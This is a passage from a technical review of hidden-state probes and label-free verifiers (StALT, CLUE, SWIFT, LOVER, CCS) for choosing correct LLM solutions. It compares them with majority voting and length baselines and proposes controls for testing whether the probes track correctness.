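StALT is the average of $m_t$ over every token after the first. $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour one layer. At the default of 1, if three layers change by 12, 5 and 4, the layer with the largest change gets 99.9% of the weight. The score therefore seems to measure little more than the change over time at a single layer. With Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.777 at every $\tau$ from nearly 0 to 10. A $\tau$ near 0 uses only the layer with the largest change. Weighting all layers equally lowered the AUROC to 0.725.

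In reasoning models, correct solutions tend to have higher StALT scores, meaning more movement per token, whereas Vilas and colleagues found less cumulative movement in correct solutions. Both findings could hold because their Cumulative signal is a total, which grows with the length of the trace, and it uses segment averages that smooth out movement between neighbouring tokens. A short solution with large changes at each token could therefore have a high StALT score and a low Cumulative signal.

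Solution length is again the strongest competing baseline. The table shows Furuya and Tanimura's AUROCs, averaged separately over three Qwen3 models and over two other reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b. "Token count" is the baseline that ranks shorter solutions as more likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | StALT, Qwen3 | Token count, Qwen3 | StALT, others | Token count, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
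| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, most other subjects | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

StALT does slightly better than counting tokens with Qwen3, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. With the other two models, counting tokens works better on every benchmark. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B solutions of similar length on MATH-500, so it measures more than length. But on this evidence, a user who doesn't know whether StALT suits their model would do better to count tokens.

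When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of problems, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while its StALT score fell steadily. They interpret the score as a sign of how much internal computation a problem demands. If so, it would be a poor way to compare models or kinds of question, though it might still help choose among solutions to one question. The AUROCs do not show whether it does, because they too pool solutions to different questions.

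### Probes that learn from labels

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use labels in about the simplest way possible. They subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning trace from those at its end, which gives one difference vector $\Delta_l$ per layer. They then average these differences over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. The two averages are called centroids. A new solution's distance from the centroid for correct solutions, $V_l$, is

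$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|\Delta_l - V_l\|,$$

and a smaller distance means a better score. The method has no weights to train, but it needs labels for all 20,000 solutions. They came from older AIME problems and harder problems in MATH.

Liang and colleagues ranked 64 candidates per question by this distance. The table compares the top candidate and a vote among the top 16 with an ordinary vote among all 64.

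| Model | Benchmark | Vote of 64 | Top candidate | Vote of top 16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| | GPQA | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| | AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| | GPQA | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% | 88.4% |
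| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| | GPQA | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% | 94.9% |

Choosing the top-scoring candidate beats the full vote in four of the nine cases, ties in two and loses in three, for an average gain of 0.8 points. Voting among the top 16 gains 3.8 points on average and never does worse than the full vote. As with LOVER, the scores work better for adjusting a vote than for replacing it. DeepConf, which uses token confidence, does worse than the vote in four of the nine cases.

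Most of these gains are uncertain because the AIME sets are small. For Polaris-4B and DeepSeek-8B, each AIME gain from the top-16 vote is a single problem. Only the Nemotron gains are larger, at four problems on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025.

Liang and colleagues also fed one model's solutions into another model and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. LOVER would need the same arrangement to judge solutions from a closed model. Ranking with Nemotron-1.5B raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 80.0%, again a gain of one problem. This shows that the arrangement can work, but it is weak evidence for their broader claim that reinforcement learning separates correct from incorrect reasoning more cleanly than supervised fine-tuning does.

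Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, train a set of decision trees called LiLaVe. It scores the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers and averages the 80 results. Training takes 1,000 labelled questions per dataset. The scores can be used to weight votes, or to save computation by accepting a single solution if it scores high and drawing more only if it scores low. LiLaVe predicted correctness with a higher AUROC than the alternatives in their tests.

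They found that hidden states from the first few tokens of a solution already predicted whether its final answer would be right, most clearly on MATH. The model had barely begun to reason at that point, so much of the signal that probes learn from these early states probably reflects the difficulty of the question.

SWIFT, from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, reads every token. It joins a token's hidden states from all the layers into one long vector and uses two linear functions to calculate a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The solution's score is the weighted average

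$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on eight labelled solutions to each of 6,000 questions per dataset. It has at most 300,000 parameters, while the reward models they compared it with have about 7 to 13 billion. On MATH, SWIFT averaged 57.5% across three generating models and three candidate-set sizes, compared with 52.9% for the best of those reward models.

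The main comparison in the SWIFT paper omits majority voting, which may be a harder baseline. With 64 candidates from Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT scored 62.6% on MATH. In Kang and colleagues' self-certainty experiments, a majority vote over 64 candidates from the same model scored 63.4%. The prompts, sampling settings and test questions may differ, but these figures give no reason to assume that SWIFT beats a majority vote.

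Two later methods score solutions step by step. *TrajSelector* (2025) passes the generating model's hidden states to a verifier with 0.6 billion parameters, which rates each step and combines the ratings to choose a solution. The verifier learns from whether final answers are correct, so it needs no step labels. STEP, from *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), trains a much smaller scorer and uses it to drop weak solutions while the model is still generating them, mainly to save time and memory.

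### When the top score only matches the vote

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026) provides the clearest test of a labelled probe as a selector. The probe is a logistic regression, the same kind of linear classifier that CCS uses. It reads the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, at layer 24 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. It was trained on solutions to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, labelled by another language model that compared each answer with the reference. It then scored 32 candidates for each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and three other factual benchmarks. A second probe did the same for Ministral-3-8B.

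| Model | Benchmark | Top probe score | Majority voting | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| | EntityQuestions | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| | NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| | SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| | EntityQuestions | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| | NQ-open | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
| | SimpleQA | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

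The probe beats voting in three of the eight comparisons, but voting is half a point better on average. Both are far below the ceiling. Changing the layer would not have helped much, since Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA varied by only three points across the 40 layers.

Yet the Qwen probe predicts correctness very well by the usual measure, with a pooled AUROC of 0.95 on TriviaQA. The score is high because the probe can recognise easy questions, even though it is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones within a question. Among solutions to the same question, the AUROC falls to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than using the frequency of each answer.

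A labelled probe can reduce its training loss by detecting which questions the model finds easy. When a question's solutions reach different answers, LOVER's loss rewards this less, because its entropy penalty falls only if the answer groups get different scores. This may be one reason LOVER sometimes matches or beats its supervised ceiling.

The probe's scores might still improve a vote. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to state the probe's confidence in words. With 16 candidates on TriviaQA, weighting each vote by the stated confidence was 1.3 points more accurate than picking the most confident candidate, but only 0.5 points more accurate than an ordinary vote (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 1.0).

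All four benchmarks ask for facts, such as the name of a person or place. A model either recalls such a fact or doesn't, and its solution contains few intermediate steps that could reveal a mistake. Arithmetic mistakes may leave clearer traces, which would fit CLUE's better results on AIME. The probe's ranking of solutions carried over to MATH-500, but its estimates of the probability that a solution is right did not.

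### Labels, computation and gains

| Method | Signal | Labels | Extra computation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Consistency | Similarity within an answer group, plus its share of the votes | Half the questions, to set the layer and $\lambda$ | Comparing saved hidden states | 0.8 to 1.8 points above voting on contested questions, with raw states |
| Chain-of-Embedding | Change across layers | None, but the sign varies by model | Simple calculations at every layer | AUROC of 0.29 to 0.42 on MATH-500 with Qwen3 |
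| Latent-trajectory signals | Change along the reasoning trace | 30% of the questions, to set thresholds | 48% fewer tokens than voting | 2.6 points above voting on average |
| StALT | Change from token to token at the most active layers | None | Simple calculations at every token and layer | AUROC of 0.60 to 0.78 on MATH-500 with reasoning models |
| CLUE | Distance from the average correct solution | 20,000 solutions | One distance per candidate | 3.8 points above voting on average, using the top 16 of 64 |
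| LiLaVe | Last 16 tokens at five layers | 1,000 questions per dataset | Running decision trees on 80 vectors | Higher AUROC than the alternatives tested |
| SWIFT | Every token at every layer | 48,000 solutions per dataset | Two linear functions per token | 4.6 points above the best ready-made reward model on MATH |
| TrajSelector | Hidden states at each step | Final-answer labels | Running a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier | Selects a solution without step labels |
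| STEP | Hidden states at each step | Correctness labels | A small scorer, offset by stopping weak solutions | Saves time and memory during generation |
| Logistic-regression probe | Last token before the answer | About 10,000 solutions | One linear function per candidate | 3.4 points below to 0.9 above voting |

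## Whether the probe reads correctness or something else

LOVER's training loss rewards consistent verdicts, but a probe can give consistent verdicts by tracking some property other than correctness. If several properties make the loss equally small, its value doesn't show which one the probe has learned. Test accuracy only partly solves this problem, because another property may coincide with correctness on the test questions but not on the questions the probe is later used for.

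### Any property can satisfy the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in December 2023 that CCS has this problem in an extreme form. The first theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* applies to any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions money. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and consider the probe

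$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

Its CCS loss on every question is

$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The terms in the bracket cancel, and either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero, so no probe can have a lower loss. Yet this probe outputs "yes" for every question about money and "no" for all others.

The second theorem covers less confident probes. It shows that for any probe and any list of verdicts, there is another probe that gives the listed verdicts and has the same loss. The new probe replaces both outputs $p$ with $1-p$ wherever the original probe's verdict differs from the list. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, because the original version favours low outputs for no good reason.

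Both theorems show that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe can track a property only if the hidden states encode it in a form that a linear function can read, but this rules out little when the training set is small. With 600 questions and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can usually fit any list of verdicts, although a probe fitted to an arbitrary list would not generalise to new questions. Which probe training finds then depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, and none of these guarantees that the probe will track truth.

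### The same argument for LOVER

The first theorem extends to LOVER with a small change. For each question, choose one answer group $A_c$ by any rule at all, and let the probe accept that group and reject the others:

$$p_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in A_c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad p_i^- = 1 - p_i^+$$

The total loss is zero whichever group the rule chose. The negation loss is zero because each candidate's probabilities are 1 and 0. The intra-group loss is zero because members of a group share the same values. The squared and entropy terms of the inter-group loss are both zero because exactly one representative has a probability of 1.

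A question with $M$ groups has $M$ perfect sets of verdicts, and the total for a training set is the product of these numbers across its questions. If 7,000 questions had three groups each, there would be $3^{7000}$ perfect sets, at most one of which is right on every question. The beekeeper's problem shows which properties pass.

| Property the probe tracks | Accepted answers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
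| Correct answer | 18 | 0 |
| Most frequent answer | 20 | 0 |
| Answer of the longest solution | 18 | 0 |
| Answer of the shortest solution | 9 | 0 |
| Answer is an even number | 18 and 20 | 1.69 |
| Solution contains a subtraction | 18, 9 and two of the three candidates for 20 | 9.69 or 13.10 |

The last two rows show that LOVER's group constraints penalise some properties that the CCS loss would allow. The probe also receives only one candidate at a time, so it can't count votes or find the longest of ten solutions. It could approximate these properties, for example by checking whether a solution exceeds a fixed length, but on many questions that would accept several groups or none. Correctness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the other candidates.

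The strongest alternatives to correctness are properties that can be read from a single hidden state and that usually belong to only one answer per question. One is the probability the model assigns to the answer. On easy questions the most probable answer is usually correct, so this property would be hard to distinguish from correctness. Another is whether someone mentioned in the prompt has endorsed the answer.

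### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds the wrong property in practice. They took film reviews that end in "positive" or "negative" and added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. With hidden states from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the label-free probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The top principal component separated the two added words instead. CCS gave two kinds of result across 50 random starting points, with a substantial number of runs separating the words perfectly.

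A second experiment replaced the words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen view of the review. The probes predicted Alice's view accurately and the true sentiment poorly. They may have only detected whether the word in her opinion matched the final word, which would have been enough without representing a character's beliefs.

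The third experiment used examples showing that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it included no stated opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while classifying texts on other topics well. The other label-free methods mostly kept their accuracy.

The effects vary between models. An instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 was less affected by the random words and tracked Alice's stated opinion only after several repetitions. This is mildly encouraging for LOVER, whose experiments all used instruction-tuned models. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiments on newer models and generally found weaker effects. They could not reproduce the company result on any of three models.

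Farquhar and colleagues predicted that methods with more consistency rules would escape crude distractions such as the words "Banana" and "Shed" but would still confuse a character's beliefs with the model's knowledge, because both are consistent. LOVER is such a method. A random word in the question appears in all its candidates, so it alone can't separate the answer groups. But if the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is 20, the feature "matches Alice's answer" selects one group and satisfies all three constraints.

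### Normalising within clusters

The added word may not cancel when the probe compares the two texts in a pair, even though both contain it. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model can represent a combination of two features separately from the features themselves. For example, one number in the hidden state might depend on the combination of the final label and the added word.

| Added word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Difference |
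|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Shed | −3 | 3 | −6 |

The averages for the "positive" and "negative" texts are both zero, so the mean subtraction in CCS changes nothing. Every pair has large and opposite values, as the CCS loss requires, but the sign depends on the added word, not the review.

Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the two hidden states in each pair. This cancels most of the information about the label and truth but keeps what the texts share, such as "Banana". The method then clusters these averages and normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. In the table, the "positive" texts with "Banana" have an average of 3, so their value becomes zero after normalisation.

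The results below are for Mistral-7B, with CCS averaged over 50 probes.

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. It doesn't help in the fourth, where the wording of the prompt changes how the model represents truth. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, it scored 65% and 76%.

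Cluster normalisation also failed to appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component in a test closer to LOVER's setting, where Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to GSM8K questions. This may be because the professor names a different number each time, so the prompts don't fall into neat clusters as they do with two words.

If this step were added to LOVER, the most obvious clusters among its branched candidates might be bare answers and worked solutions. If nearly all the bare answers are wrong, subtracting each cluster's average would remove much of the truth signal along with the distraction. Mean subtraction in CCS needs balanced answers for the same reason.

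### Stress tests on worked solutions

Canavan and colleagues ran the most relevant stress tests of label-free probes in February 2026. For each GSM8K question, they gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution, followed by a claim that the first was more correct. They made each contrast pair by ending one copy of this text with "True" and the other with "False". They then made one of the solutions, chosen at random, stand out in one of three ways. They compared CCS and principal-component probes with several prompting methods and with probes trained on easier labelled data. For each test, the table also gives a plausible counterpart in a pool of LOVER's candidates.

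| Test | Result | Counterpart among sampled solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt agrees with one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points | The user suggests an answer, and some candidates agree |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points | Candidates differ in layout or emphasis |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points | Candidates differ in style |
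| All training solutions are correct | CCS and principal-component probes did significantly worse | A strong model answers most questions correctly |
| Some questions have no definite answer | No label-free method became suitably uncertain | Users ask for opinions, or every candidate is wrong |

The professor's opinion probably misleads the probe more than the punctuation does because the model represents it more prominently. LOVER's benchmarks don't test the effect of such opinions, since their questions don't normally suggest an answer. Differences in style look fairly harmless when only the tense changes, but LOVER's pools contain both bare numbers and full calculations, which differ much more.

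Naturally occurring features also skewed the verdicts. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's verdicts matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a set of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

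The tests of unbalanced training sets also covered lists of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training lists were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. In a blog post on the same research, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute the already low scores on balanced data to distracting features such as length. The safe and malicious lists were similar in length, so a probe that tracked length would not have distinguished them.

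This test only loosely matches LOVER's situation, because LOVER apparently doesn't subtract the mean. An excess of correct solutions would harm LOVER mainly by producing more unanimous questions.

For questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A good method should give the opinions scores in the middle of its range. If $G$ and $P$ are the scores for GSM8K and the opinions, the relative confidence on GSM8K is

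$$\frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean. Suppose the variance is 4 for GSM8K and 1 for the opinions. With equal means, the relative confidence is 80%. If the means are 4 apart, it falls to 31%, because the scores then mostly separate mathematics from politics.

Every method without labels for this task scored below 60%, where identical distributions would give 50%. Some of these methods had an AUROC over 0.8 on GSM8K. CCS had learned to separate the two sources. A prompting method that repeatedly relabelled its own examples came to treat all politically liberal answers as correct.

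LOVER might do worse on such questions because its inter-group loss would push the probe to assign full confidence to one of the opinions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

If the most prominent property in the hidden states is not correctness, a less prominent one may be. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the first principal components. In one version, each probe voted for or against depending on whether it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples.

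A second version used labels, but only for an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. Each probe's weight was proportional to $\exp(a/0.1)$, where $a$ is its AUROC on the easy task minus 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. A third version trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and a supervised loss for the easy ones.

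None of these methods worked reliably. Ensembles of principal components were the only ones that followed accuracy more closely than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid the toxicity distraction. With the 70-billion-parameter model, training only on the easy comparisons gave the best result on the malicious commands, an AUROC of 0.87. The share of safe examples did not affect this result because the method never uses the training lists. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67.

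Labelled easy questions would still be a natural addition to LOVER, though the verifier would then no longer be strictly unsupervised. A program can easily generate simple arithmetic questions with known answers. Even a few would penalise a probe that tracks a stated opinion, provided that some of them include a wrong opinion.

### What length and format can already do

The studies so far add distractions on purpose, but ordinary candidates already differ in length and format. Even when a probe is trained with correctness labels, much of its success may come from these differences. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested such a probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times. The model answered each logic question four times, and the probe chose one of the answers. The table covers only questions that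 received both right and wrong answers.

| Candidates | Questions | Probe correct | Length and format correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled answers | 39 | 34 | 35 | 23.0 |
| Only readable answers | 32 | 27 | 24 | 20.7 |

The rival selector used the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the text had a final-answer line, and whether the model had run out of tokens. It did slightly better than the probe in the first pool because 34 of the 39 questions had at least one unreadable answer. For 26 questions, avoiding unreadable answers guaranteed a correct choice. Without the unreadable answers, the probe led by three questions, too few to rule out chance.

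The visible text can explain more of a probe's success than its length and format do. Kirin also used a probe to compare pairs of answers to the same question after only 48 tokens, normally before either had stated a conclusion. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and a simple classifier based on the words in those tokens did so in 75%. In a larger set of pairs, most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong answer was closer to stating its conclusion, so the probe may have been detecting how soon an answer would conclude.

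Larger reasoning models show a similar pattern. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes with correctness labels on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probes' advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful margin.

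With the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the step at which a solution became unrecoverable did not beat a rule based only on the solution's length in any of ten runs.

None of these probes is LOVER, and two of the comparisons pool answers to different questions. But the probes were trained on correctness labels, an advantage LOVER lacks. If a labelled probe barely beats length and format, a label-free probe needs to be tested against the same baselines before anyone concludes that it recognises sound reasoning.

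### A possible shortcut in LOVER's candidates

Wang and colleagues argue that LOVER scores solutions on correctness, whereas CoT-Decoding responds more to format, but none of their experiments holds format fixed. Two features of their results fit the hypothesis raised earlier that part of LOVER's gain on GSM8K comes from detecting whether a candidate shows its steps.

First, layer 5 does almost as well as layer 20 under the sum rule. A layer this early is more likely to represent whether a text contains a calculation than whether the calculation is right.

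The second is the mixture of bare answers and worked solutions that first-token branching produces. In the earlier example of the 16 glasses, all four bare answers are 60, and the one worked solution reaches the correct answer, 64. Suppose a probe gives every bare answer 0.2 and every worked solution 0.9, whether or not the calculation is right. The totals are 0.8 for 60 and 0.9 for 64, so the sum rule picks the correct answer. "Contains worked steps" also satisfies LOVER's loss perfectly on this question, because exactly one answer group has that property.

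On GSM8K, a single answer from Mistral, prompted with worked examples, is correct slightly more often than the candidate with the highest LOVER score at layer 20. Choosing a candidate at random might therefore do about as well as choosing the one with the highest score.

The max-rule result counts against the hypothesis. A clean detector of worked steps at layer 5 should also do well with that rule, but the layer 5 score is only 36.3%. Layer 20 must provide something that layer 5 doesn't, unless the gap is due to luck in training. The hypothesis also requires worked solutions to concentrate on one answer. If they scatter over several answers while the bare ones agree, LOVER's loss is lower when it accepts the bare ones. The paper doesn't report how many candidates of each kind there were, so the hypothesis remains untested.

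### Evidence that probes track correctness

With Mistral, LOVER answered 123 more GSM8K questions correctly than a majority vote did. A probe that followed only the most frequent answer would never beat the vote, so LOVER isn't doing only that. It could still be following the answer that the model would expect after more thought, since branching can leave that answer in the minority.

LOVER's advantage over voting carried over to new tasks and subjects, which a property tied to the wording of grade-school problems could not explain. This transfer doesn't show that the probe reads correctness, because the presence of worked steps, a readable answer and the model's confidence also transfer between tasks.

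*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides better evidence that hidden states can hold a signal that transfers between datasets. It compares labelled probes with the best of four classifiers that use only features of the question. The probe added about 3 points or less for Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of factual questions, but 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on balanced samples from two established benchmarks. When Kazei moved the Llama probe to another dataset without retraining, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The same transfer collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

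The Llama result makes it hard to claim that probes only read surface features. However, those probes read the hidden state before the model had written anything, so they would give every candidate for a question the same score. They show that a model can represent whether it is likely to answer a question correctly, but a selector has to identify which of the model's answers is right.

Probes can fail badly on kinds of mistakes they weren't trained on. Kirin trained other probes to rank answers from public datasets, in which many of the wrong answers were right answers that had been deliberately corrupted. These probes ranked the held-out answers well above chance. On the model's own sampled answers, their AUROC for correctness was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing, though this test had only 16 questions. LOVER avoids this particular mismatch by training on the model's own solutions.

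Subhnil and colleagues offer modest evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness that the eleven text features don't capture. Adding their probe's score to those features improved the prediction of correctness, though a stronger analysis of the text might have found the same information.

### Controls for a convincing test

A test of LOVER could separate these explanations without new theory, and several of the controls can reuse saved hidden states.

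| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Use only candidates with worked steps and readable answers | Whether LOVER's lead depends on differences in format |
| Select by length and format from the same candidates | How much of the lead needs no hidden states |
| Train a text classifier on the same solutions with the same loss | Whether hidden states add anything to the visible text |
| Report results separately for questions where the majority is wrong | Whether the probe finds correct minority answers or mostly confirms popular ones |
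| Compare right and wrong candidates within each question | Whether the probe does more than recognise easy questions |
| Add a wrong suggested answer to some prompts | Whether the probe follows an endorsement |
| Retrain with candidates assigned to answer groups at random | How much the logical constraints contribute |
| Fix the layer in advance and train from many starting points | Whether the result depends on a lucky choice |

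The first control matters most for the GSM8K results. It also makes the test more like ordinary use of current models, which normally show their reasoning. The fourth control matters most for how useful a selector is in practice, because a verifier can improve on a majority vote only when the majority is wrong.

The text classifier in the third row should be strong. Kirin found that a fine-tuned language model reading the same 48 tokens matched the hidden-state probe in several comparisons where a weaker text classifier did worse. If a probe beats only simple text features, its advantage may come from better text comprehension, which a separate language model could provide without access to the generating model's internals.

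The researchers should also choose the margin that counts as success before they see the results, as Subhnil and colleagues did. Thirty-two questions are too few to tell whether a difference of three correct choices is due to chance. The 1,319 test questions in GSM8K could be enough to detect a difference of a few points, if enough of them still have both right and wrong candidates after the first control.
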